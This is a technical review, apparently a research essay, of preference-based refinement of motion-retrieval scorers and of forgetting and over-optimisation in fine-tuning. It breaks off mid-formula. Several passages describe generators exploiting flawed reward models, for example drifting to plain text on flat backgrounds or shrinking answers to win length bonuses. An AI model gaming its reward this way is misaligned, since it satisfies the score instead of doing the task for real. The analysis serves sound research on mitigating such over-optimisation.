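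On the smaller KIT-ML dataset, text-to-motion R@1 rises from 52.84% to 53.27% and motion-to-text R@1 from 52.98% to 55.11%. Nearly all the before-and-after percentages match multiples of 1/704, so the first gain probably amounts to three captions and the second to 15. The paper's claim that SPL consistently beats the other models on KIT-ML is slightly too strong, because LaMP, another retrieval model, does better on text-to-motion R@2 (74.80% against 73.58%) and R@3 (84.70% against 84.52%).

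The comparison also lacks a control that trains ReAlign for the same number of extra steps without the mined pairs. This control is needed if training falls back to the original objective after each success, because the refined model then gets more ordinary training as well as the mined pairs, and either could have produced the gain. If training skips successes instead, the mined pairs must be responsible, and the improvement at R@1 would mean that fixing the worst mistakes also helps with milder ones.

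The only evidence that the refined scorer is also better at ranking generated motions is the modest advantage of the generators tuned with it.

### What MotionRFT changed

In *MotionRFT*, Tan and colleagues keep the loss and the rule for choosing pairs, but score pairs by plain cosine similarity, with no trainable scale factor. The scorer can therefore no longer lower its loss by shrinking $\tau$, though embedding collapse is still possible.

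This change also makes SPL much less sensitive to the size of a mistake. If the cosine similarities are 0.70 for the true motion and 0.75 for the wrong one, the true motion has a probability of 0.49 and the gradient with respect to each score is 0.51. If the true motion's similarity falls to 0.30, the gradient rises only to 0.61. With a scale factor of 20, the original gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 1, as in the earlier example, and the gradient with respect to the cosine similarity is 0.73 × 20, or about 15. Settings such as the learning rate may therefore not carry over from one version to the other.

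The larger change is a new scorer, MotionReward, which maps motions recorded as joint positions, joint rotations, or HumanML3D's mixed features into one space. It has separate parts for judging fit to the text, human preference, and whether a motion is real. On HumanML3D's features, its R@1 is 67.74% for text-to-motion and 67.92% for motion-to-text. Both are lower than the SPL-refined ReAlign's scores, but MotionReward's R@10 is higher, at 98.37% and 98.44%. The comparison table leaves out the SPL-refined ReAlign.

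These figures do not show how much SPL contributed to MotionReward. In the section on SPL's effect, Tan and colleagues repeat the earlier ReAlign results instead of testing MotionReward with and without SPL, so the later paper adds little new evidence that SPL works.

### False negatives

If the highest-scored "wrong" motion also fits the caption (a false negative), SPL penalizes the scorer for correctly giving it a high score. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that mining may produce noisy or ambiguous pairs.

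Near-duplicate captions make this likely. Their examples include "A human walks forward" and "Someone is walking forward", which describe the same action but belong to different recordings. Mirroring adds duplicates, because a caption such as "a man kicks" fits both the original clip and its mirror image.

TMR's results give a rough idea of how common false negatives are. On the full HumanML3D test set, its R@1 is 5.68% when only the exact recording counts as correct, and 11.60% in *MotionRFT*, which also accepts any motion whose caption is at least 0.95 similar. So for about 6% of captions, the top result was a near-duplicate that the strict rule marked as wrong. The true share of false negatives is probably higher, because two captions can describe the same motion in very different words.

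Such a pair can do damage. Suppose recording A has the caption "a person walks forward" and recording B has "a human walks forward". The scorer gives the two captions almost the same vector, so it ranks the motions in almost the same order for both. Say it ranks B first and A twelfth.

- For A's caption, the retrieval has failed, so SPL pushes B away from it. B also moves away from its own caption, because the two captions have nearly the same vector.
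- For B's caption, the retrieval has succeeded. If training skips successes, nothing pulls B back until B itself drops out of the top ten. If training falls back to the original objective, B's match with its own caption gets stronger again.

How successes are handled therefore affects both the harm done by false negatives and the risk of embedding collapse. The update also pushes the two captions apart, so the text encoder may learn to treat "person" and "human" as different in meaning.

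### Do weaker scorers mine more false negatives?

Tan and colleagues argue that weaker retrieval models are more likely to mine incorrect pairs. One reason is that a weaker scorer fails more often, and each failure produces a pair that might be false.

A study of text retrieval seems to suggest the opposite. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that false negatives become more common as a retrieval model improves. A good model gives its highest scores to relevant documents, so the unlabelled documents it ranks above the labelled match are often relevant too.

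Both claims can be true if one is about the number of false negatives and the other about their share. Take some invented figures for 1,000 captions:

| Scorer | Failed retrievals | Share that are false negatives | False negatives | Useful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Stronger | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |

The weaker scorer mines twice as many false negatives, but a much larger share of its pairs are useful. On these figures, false negatives alone would not explain why refinement harms the weaker scorer more. Settling this for motion would require inspecting a sample of mined pairs from each scorer and counting how many rejected motions fit the caption. Neither EasyTune nor MotionRFT reports such a count.

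### Ways to filter them out

One option is to drop negatives with very similar captions, as Petrovich and colleagues did when training TMR, using a similarity threshold of 0.8. Tan and colleagues discuss a separate 0.95 threshold from the TMR work, which determines what counts as correct when testing a model. Their description of SPL includes no caption filter, though one would be easy to add before choosing the rejected motion.

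A caption filter misses paraphrases that the language model rates as dissimilar. It may also discard some of the most useful negatives, because "kicks with the left leg" and "kicks with the right leg" share almost every word but describe different motions.

Developers of text-retrieval models also use positive-aware mining, which discards candidates that score above the known match or too close to it, for instance anything over 95% of its score. Such candidates may well be relevant too. This rule wouldn't work in SPL without changes, because all of SPL's negatives score higher than the true motion and the filter would remove every pair.

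SPL therefore trains on the examples that both semi-hard selection and positive-aware mining avoid. These examples are the scorer's clearest mistakes if the captions are precise and each caption fits only one recording. When captions are vague or repeated, they are also the labels in the dataset most likely to be wrong. Filtering candidates by caption and then taking the highest-scored remaining motion would keep most of SPL's benefit while removing the obvious duplicates, but nobody appears to have tested this for SPL.

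### Random, mined and generated negatives

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of negatives in text retrieval. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with InfoNCE on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The random and mined settings used 15 negatives per query. They mined negatives with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, rather than from the model's own mistakes as SPL does.

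They also had a large language model write negatives, which are passages that look relevant to the query but do not answer it. The table gives averages over the four datasets. NDCG@10 scores the top ten results out of 100, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. Recall@10 is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten.

| Negatives used in training | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
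|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.81 | 72.72 |
| Mined | 64.65 | 71.70 |
| Generated with a simple prompt | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| Generated with step-by-step reasoning | 11.45 | 14.26 |
| Mined, plus some from the simple prompt | 63.05 | 70.25 |
| Mined, plus reasoned ones and a correction | 66.55 | 74.09 |

Random negatives were somewhat too easy, and mined ones raised NDCG@10 by 1.84 points. But they lowered recall by 1.02 points, with drops on three of the four datasets. This may be because hard negatives improve the order of the top results, while false negatives among them push some relevant documents out of the results, though the study does not test this.

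Training only on generated negatives gave results close to zero. The mined negatives were also hard, but they helped, so hardness alone cannot be the cause. Zhang and colleagues identify two problems with the generated passages. Many were vague or off topic, and about 24% formed clusters that contained no other kind of text. The passages also had a recognisable style, so a model can lower its loss by ranking human-written text above machine-written text, without learning what is relevant. This does not help in the test, where all the documents come from the ordinary collection.

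The training records support the second explanation. When mined and generated negatives were mixed, each generated negative initially had 1.34 times the weight of a mined one in the gradient calculation. Late in training, this ratio fell below 0.005, which means the model had learned to rule out the generated negatives. They still interfered because their gradients remained large but pointed less and less in the direction that helps the model distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

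The near-zero scores may mean that Qwen3-0.6B never learned to retrieve, rather than that bad negatives destroyed a good retrieval model. It appears to have started as a general language model, and the table has no result for it before training. If it never learned, the experiment is strong evidence that bad negatives can prevent learning, but weaker evidence about refining a model such as ReAlign, which already works well.

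### What this means for motion

SPL avoids the shortcut based on style because both motions in each pair are recordings, but it therefore never trains the scorer on the kind of motion that the generator will produce. Adding generated motions as negatives could address this, but it could also bring the shortcut back. The EasyTune reward model can already distinguish real motions from generated ones to some extent, even without a caption. A scorer that learned to give every generated motion a low score would be no better at choosing between two of them.

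The best setting in the table suggests a more careful approach. Zhang and colleagues have a language model list the requirements a relevant document meets, then write a passage that breaks just one of them, for example by describing events from 2017 when the query asks about 2019. They also add a loss term that spreads out the scores of the generated passages, so that it is harder to tell from the score where a passage came from.

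On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, mined negatives alone gave an NDCG@10 of 56.75. Adding the one-requirement passages raised the score to 57.61, and adding the loss term as well raised it to 59.02. Using ten generated passages per query instead of three raised it to 60.65.

For motion, an equivalent negative would get one detail of the caption wrong, such as a figure that walks forward while squatting when the text says to stand up first. The preferred motion and the negative should both be recordings or both come from the generator, to keep the scorer from relying on style. Such pairs would target the errors that Tan and colleagues observed in over-tuned generators. A search through existing recordings may never find these errors.

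## Whether forgetting is easier than learning

For each pair it mines, SPL is designed to raise the true motion's score and lower the wrong motion's score. Tan and colleagues call the first learning and the second forgetting, and assert that "forgetting is inherently simpler than learning". They use this claim to explain why refining a weaker retrieval model can make training collapse.

The explanation holds only if lowering a wrong example's score is easier than raising a right example's score and also does more damage to the scorer's accuracy on other examples. If forgetting were easier but no more damaging, SPL would get rid of its mistakes faster. Tan and colleagues test neither claim, and most of the relevant evidence comes from language models.

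### Equal pushes, unequal effects

The SPL loss pushes the true motion's score $R_w$ up and the wrong motion's score $R_l$ down with the same strength, $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigns to the true motion.

However, training can change the scores only by changing the encoders' parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two scores with respect to those parameters. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ then has these effects:

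$$\Delta R_w \approx \eta(1-P)\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta R_l \approx \eta(1-P)\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The squared lengths measure how easily each score moves, and the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how far the two move together. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.5$. In units of $\eta(1-P)$, the true motion's score falls by 0.5 and the wrong one's falls by 2.5. The gap improves by 2, but only through forgetting. If we swap the two squared lengths, the true motion's score rises by 2.5 and the wrong one's rises by 0.5. Recording both changes during SPL would show which case is typical, but Tan and colleagues do not report them.

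If the scorer could move every vector independently, learning would have a slight advantage. For vectors of length 1, the squared gradient length is proportional to $1-s^2$, where $s$ is the cosine between caption and motion. With cosines of 0.70 for the true motion and 0.75 for the wrong one, $1-s^2$ is 0.51 and 0.44, respectively. Any advantage for forgetting must therefore come from the encoders' shared parameters, which produce every vector, so that an update for one pair also moves all the others.

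### A geometric illustration

An illustration that comes from none of the papers may explain why the claim sounds plausible. In the 256 dimensions that TMR uses, the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 0.06. About 99.9% of random directions have a cosine below 0.2 with a given caption, and fewer than one in $10^{38}$ have a cosine above 0.7. The right motion's vector therefore has to be in a tiny region, but a wrong one can go almost anywhere else.

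Large random changes therefore nearly always reduce the similarity between a motion and its matching caption. If their cosine similarity is 0.70, a random step of length 1 lowers it to about 0.5 and almost never raises it. A random step of length 0.01, however, raises it about 47% of the time.

A gradient step moves towards the caption or away from it, rather than in a random direction, so the geometry does not make a forgetting update more likely to succeed than a learning update. But the geometry does suggest that thousands of updates on other pairs will, as a side effect, tend to move true pairs apart, whether those updates raised or lowered scores.

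### When forgetting runs away

The clearest case of damage from forgetting is in machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the unwanted text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older language model, using the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers trained the model on all 200 authors, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. To check whether the model behaved as if it had never seen those authors, the researchers used a statistical test to compare it with a model trained without them. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

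When the model had to forget two authors (40 answers), gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and then got much worse. With 5% or 10% of the authors, gradient ascent never reached 0.05. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish. Adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the data to be kept, did not prevent the decline. By contrast, learning all 200 authors took about 625 updates at the same peak learning rate and left a working model.

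The reason is that learning slows down as it succeeds, while forgetting by gradient ascent speeds up. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, ordinary training pushes its logit up with strength $1-p$, and gradient ascent pushes it down with the same strength. At $p = 0.5$, both pushes are 0.5. The upward push shrinks to 0.01 once learning has raised $p$ to 0.99, but the downward push grows to 0.99 as forgetting lowers $p$ to 0.01.

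Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), multiplies each forgetting update by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current probability of the unwanted answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 1$, falls to 0.02 by the time the answer is 100 times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier, the researchers prove that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

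On TOFU, NPO was much more stable than gradient ascent. With a retain loss, it was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting of 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's ability. NPO differs from gradient ascent only in how it weights the gradients, so the comparison is good evidence that gradient ascent causes collapse because its updates don't shrink as the model forgets. Increasing the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence structure and answer formats while NPO removes the specific facts.

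These results support the claim that forgetting does more damage than learning, at least when the pressure to forget does not weaken. They give less support to the claim that forgetting is easy. Lowering a probability took only a few updates, but removing one set of facts without affecting anything else was difficult.

### Where the lost probability goes

Even a single step of forgetting can do damage, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one output's probability raises the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that most of the lost probability moves to the other output that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

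In the simplest case, where each output has its own logit, pushing one output down raises the logit of every other output in proportion to its current probability. The table shows an invented example with four outputs and one deliberately large step ($\eta = 1$).

| Output | Before | After lowering D | After raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 47.4% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 46.3% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
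| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Lowering D's probability also cuts the probabilities of B and C by nearly half, although the update didn't target them. If B was the right answer, the model is now worse. Raising B's probability lowers A's and slightly increases those of C and D.

This helps explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely during training, even though its loss is pairwise, like SPL's. Ren and Sutherland also tracked variations of the two answers and found that none became more likely. They suggest that the probability goes to some other output the model already favoured, which may be why DPO-trained models start repeating phrases. With ordinary training on good answers, the preferred answer rarely became less likely.

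They find that the effect is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when people or another model wrote the answers in advance. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same for models that handle both images and text, and traces the instability to easy negatives, whose gradients stay too large even when the loss is small.

### Old samples and the weight of failures

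Policy-gradient training avoids some of this by learning from outputs that the current model has just produced, which is called on-policy training. An output with a probability of 1% appears in about 1% of these samples, so training rarely pushes its probability down further. Off-policy training uses older samples or samples from another model, so it can keep lowering the probability of outputs that the current model would hardly ever produce.

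*Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies how much weight successes and failures should have. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each output's update by its reward minus a baseline $V$. If half the samples earn 1 and half earn 0, setting $V = 0.5$ gives successes a weight of +0.5 and failures −0.5. Lowering $V$ to 0.3 changes these weights to +0.7 and −0.3, which favours learning over forgetting.

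With on-policy samples, this makes no difference on average, as with any constant added to every reward. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds the following term to the expected update, where $\mu$ is the distribution that the samples come from:

$$\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This term is zero when $\mu$ is the current model. When $\mu$ is an older model, the term trains the current model to imitate that model's samples, as both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out. Lowering the baseline therefore helps both by weakening the push against failures and by keeping the model close to outputs it has data on.

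Arnal and colleagues prove that training improves the model as long as the baseline $V$ is no higher than the average reward. They conclude that on-policy training can safely learn from both successes and failures, while off-policy training benefits from emphasising successes.

An independent comparison gives this only moderate support. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), off-policy training with the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four, including MATH-500 (79.2% versus 70.2%), but lower on the other three, which all consist of competition problems.

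Weights that sum to zero may also fail to balance successes and failures. *ASymPO* (2026) examines training where the sampling model's probabilities are unavailable. Two outputs with weights of +1 and −1 can then contribute very different amounts to the loss, because the current model may assign one a far lower probability than the other.

### Learning from failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that a model can learn mainly from its failures without getting worse, which suggests that forgetting is not always harmful. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that penalising wrong answers can in some settings improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *AGPO* (2026) sets out the objective, which gives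 correct answers a reward of $+\lambda$ and wrong ones −1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the model learns only from its wrong answers.

The arithmetic behind the squeezing effect can also make this work. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 50%, two different correct answers with 30% and 15%, and another wrong answer with 5%. One large step against the most likely wrong answer lowers it to 32% and raises the others to 43%, 19% and 6%, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 45% to 62%. A step that instead rewards the 30% answer raises it to 56% but lowers the other correct answer to 12%. Learning from successes can therefore reduce variety, which matters for pass@k.

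Unlike in the earlier example, the wrong answer was the model's most likely answer. Lowering its probability raised the probability of the alternatives, most of which were correct. If the model had almost no chance of answering correctly, pushing down one wrong answer would mostly make other wrong answers more likely.

Hu and colleagues found a case where learning from failures did not work, even with on-policy samples. They trained two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a single mathematics problem, with one attempt per round and no baseline. When the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, LLaMA went from solving the problem about 10% of the time to every time within about 200 rounds, and its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. When the reward was 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, both models failed to learn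 the problem, and their test accuracy kept falling.

Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same on-policy update, on average, as rewards of −1 and 0, because the two schemes differ only by a constant. The likely problem with the second scheme is noise. At a 10% success rate, rewards of 0 and 1 change the model in one round out of ten, always towards a correct answer. Rewards of −1 and 0 change it in nine rounds out of ten, each time only away from one particular wrong answer. If the model stops finding correct answers, a reward of −1 keeps altering it without any information about what would be correct, whereas a reward of 0 leaves it almost unchanged.

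In the same experiments, learning a problem that the model initially solved less than 5% of the time also did damage. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model still learned to solve that problem, but its test accuracy then dropped below that of the untuned model. Subtracting a GRPO-style baseline prevented the drop in two of five LLaMA runs and three of five Qwen runs.

### The study of correct-only rewards

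In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report collapses that seem to support the asymmetry. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems with less text. Every correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Some runs also penalized wrong answers according to their length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets. The untuned model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

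| Penalty weight | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| 0, another run | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

All three runs with a penalty collapsed. Even with a weight of 0.01, the model collapsed by step 800. But one of the two runs without a penalty also collapsed. If the penalty had no effect and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the survivor would be a run without a penalty 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues count collapses across all their methods in all eight cases with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers and in one of the six without. This is stronger evidence, but the methods also differ in other ways.

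The explanation for the collapse is also uncertain. It assumes that longer wrong answers lose more points, but under the printed reward formula they lose fewer, because the formula multiplies the penalty by $1-\ell/L$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ the maximum. With a weight of 0.10 and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 points and one of 7,000 tokens loses 0.015. If the formula is right, the penalty encourages long wrong answers and cannot directly explain why the answers became so short.

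GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation offers a simpler explanation for why a tiny weight can matter. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, only their lengths distinguish them, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as 0.10. The same is true when all 16 answers are correct, which happens in about 19% of groups if the model solves a problem 90% of the time. Training on those groups rewards only brevity, which could explain the collapse without a penalty.

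The most informative run on forgetting rewarded accuracy alone. GRPO still penalizes wrong answers in that case, because their reward is below the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the model's accuracy was 88.8%, the same as before tuning, and its answers were 26% shorter. The study therefore shows that length rewards can be dangerous, but not that penalizing wrong answers is.

### What separates the cases

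| Training | Where the negatives come from | Push on a negative as it becomes unlikely | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Fixed texts | Grows | Collapse |
| NPO | Fixed texts | Fades | Much more stable |
| DPO | Usually fixed answers | Fades as the pair separates | Both answers often lose probability |
| Rewards of −1 and 0 | Current model, one at a time | Occurs less often | Failure to learn |
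| GRPO on accuracy alone | Current model, alongside correct answers | Occurs less often | Stable |

Forgetting does the most harm when training keeps lowering the probability of outputs that are already unlikely and the push does not weaken. Fresh samples help, but they were not enough in the runs by Hu and colleagues when almost every update was a noisy push away from a failed output.

Whether the negatives are really wrong also matters. The answers in TOFU were fluent and correct, so training the model against them may have damaged language skills that its other answers rely on. But a model can still improve despite mistaken negatives, as Rad and colleagues' did with a verifier that randomly rejected 70% of correct programs.

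### How much carries over to a retrieval model

Some of the mechanisms apply only weakly to SPL. Gradient ascent can lower a log-probability without limit, whereas SPL works with cosines, which cannot go below −1. SPL's push also fades once the true motion scores well above the wrong one, at a rate that depends on the scale factor. If the true motion's cosine is 0.2 higher, a scale factor of 20 leaves a push of 0.02. With the plain cosine used in *MotionRFT*, the push is 0.45, and it cannot fall below 0.12. But in both versions, SPL stops using a caption's pair once the true motion is back among the top K.

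The squeezing effect does not carry over directly either, because SPL's softmax covers only two motions, so lowering the probability of one always raises the other's. SPL also chooses its negatives from the motions its scorer currently rates highest, and in language models, forgetting is safest when negatives are fresh and highly scored.

Like unlearning, SPL can cause damage through shared parameters. An update against one motion also changes the vectors of similar motions and captions, and the pairwise loss doesn't measure whether those still match. The risk is greatest with false negatives, where SPL pushes a motion away from a caption it fits, much as unlearning lowers the probability of a fluent and correct answer. In the TOFU experiments, NPO worked best alongside continued training on the data to be kept. SPL has an equivalent only if it returns to the original contrastive objective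 after each successful retrieval, and the descriptions by Tan and colleagues conflict on whether it does.

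## Protecting the generator when the reward model stays weak

Refinement may leave a scorer only slightly better, as it did with ReAlign. Developers can still tune a generator with a flawed scorer if they limit the harm its errors do. They can limit how much the generator changes, change how each update uses the score, add other scorers, or correct for known error rates.

### Penalising distance from the original generator

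Tuning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ ideally reweights each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score. Suppose one kind of bad image makes up 1 in 10,000 outputs before tuning, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than everything else. After tuning, such images make up 1.5% of outputs if $\lambda = 0.1$ and 69% if $\lambda = 0.05$.

A small change in the penalty can determine whether a rare flaw becomes common in the generator's outputs. The penalty suppresses rare good outputs just as strongly, because the formula includes an output's score but not its actual quality.

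Computing the exact probability of a finished image is impractical for a diffusion model, so the penalty compares predictions instead. The training software adds noise to an image, runs both the tuned network and the original network on it, and penalises the squared difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(y_t,t\,|\,x)-v_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t\,|\,x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

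Here $y_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $v$ is a network's prediction. Every update requires an extra pass through the original network.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It uses two rewards that cover only part of what makes an image good. GenEval checks the number, colour and position of objects, and the text reward checks whether the words in the image are legible. Neither measures how good the image looks, so three scorers not used in the tuning can reveal damage that the rewards miss. Flow-GRPO in the table is a version of GRPO for image generators.

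| Reward | Method | Task score | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | 0.63 objects, 0.59 text | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Objects | Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Objects | Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Objects | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| Objects | CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
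| Text | Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Text | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Text | CRD | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

Without a penalty, Flow-GRPO makes the images worse on all three outside scorers. Adding the penalty prevented most of this over-optimisation. ImageReward and PickScore end up above their starting values, while the task score is the same as without it for objects and only 0.01 lower for text.

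*GRPO-Guard* (2026), a study of over-optimisation in image generators, reports that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO learn the text task much more slowly. This makes a penalty a poor remedy when the reward model is so flat that the generator already learns slowly.

### An anchor that tightens as the score rises

DiffusionNFT, also in the table, trains faster than Flow-GRPO because it does not store the chain of denoising steps. Such methods can drift badly. In DiffusionNFT's results for text, 97% of the text is legible, but ImageReward falls from 0.87 to −0.81.

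Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), the method of Zhu and colleagues, tries to keep the speed and prevent the drift. It starts from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt, so it cancels when CRD subtracts the group's average from both sides. Training then adjusts the generator until the difference between any two images' log-ratios equals the difference between their scores divided by $\lambda$. For example, if two images differ by 2 in score and $\lambda$ is 1, training should make the higher-scoring image $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the other, and then stop increasing the gap.

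However, the reference in CRD's formula is a delayed copy of the generator being tuned, because a reference that has fallen far behind gives noisy estimates. Each time the copy catches up, the formula starts pushing the generator toward the better image again. After three full rounds, the likelihood of the better image relative to the other would have grown about 400-fold. When Zhu and colleagues let the reference catch up quickly, training converged faster, but the KL divergence from the original generator became large and unstable, and the generator ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

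CRD therefore lets the reference follow the tuned generator more slowly and adds a KL penalty that keeps the tuned generator close to the original, with two changes to the usual penalty. The first concerns classifier-free guidance, in which a network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. CRD generates its training images without guidance to save time. The original generator is much weaker without guidance, so an ordinary penalty would pull the tuned generator towards poor images. CRD instead compares the tuned generator's predictions with the original's guided predictions.

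The second change multiplies the penalty for each image by its raw score, scaled to between 0 and 1, so an image that scores 0.1 gets a tenth of the full penalty. The generator can then quickly change the images that score poorly, while the penalty is strongest on high-scoring images, where the generator may be exploiting the reward model. However, the penalty now depends on the same flawed scorer, so it also gives less protection to a good image that gets a low score by mistake.

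On the object task, CRD has the best aesthetic score and PickScore in the table. On the text task, it does no better than Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty, which has the same task score and a higher ImageReward. The evidence that CRD's anchor protects quality better than an ordinary penalty is therefore mixed, and the main argument for CRD is that it trains faster.

### Stopping early and changing fewer weights

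Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before true quality falls. It adds no computation to each update, but developers need a measure of quality that the tuning does not optimise, such as human ratings or a held-out scorer. *GRPO-Guard* warns that early stopping may also leave the generator under-tuned.

The Flow-GRPO results suggest that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping. The two methods would work equally well if true quality depended only on distance from the original model, as in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. But the two generators tuned on objects have the same task score and very different quality, so the path that training takes matters as well as how far the reward has risen. Early stopping also ends training at the same point for every prompt, although quality may peak at different times for different prompts.

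Loading a saved checkpoint restores the generator after a sudden collapse but does not fix the cause, so resuming with the same settings could lead to another collapse. The failure that Cheng and colleagues traced through five updates would leave little time to intervene.

Low-rank updates restrict which changes the generator can make. LoRA, the usual method, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

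$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $k$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. At rank 32, a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix has 65,536 trained values instead of about a million. Removing the change restores the original generator, so a KL penalty does not require a second copy of it in memory.

Low-rank updates alone do not prevent over-optimisation. *GRPO-Guard* used rank 32 for its baseline runs, which still overfitted the reward badly enough for human evaluators to notice. Zhu and colleagues also used rank 32 in the experiment where the generator ended up producing text on flat backgrounds. Without matching runs that train all the weights, we cannot tell whether low rank reduced the damage.

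### When clipping fails

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates with the same batch of outputs. To keep any one batch from changing the generator too much, they track the ratio $\rho$ between an output's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. For an output with advantage $A$, the objective is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

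If an output's advantage is positive, the gradient vanishes once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, so training stops making that output more likely. If the advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$, so training stops making the output less likely.

*GRPO-Guard* shows that half of this clipping mechanism fails in flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and include Stable Diffusion 3.5. During Flow-GRPO training, no samples were clipped for exceeding $1+\varepsilon$ at any denoising step. Many samples fell below $1-\varepsilon$, but only at the final step. Clipping therefore never limited the updates towards high-scoring images.

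A simple calculation suggests why. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise, and if an update shifts the predicted image by $\delta$, measured in units of that noise, then

$$\log\rho = \delta z - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

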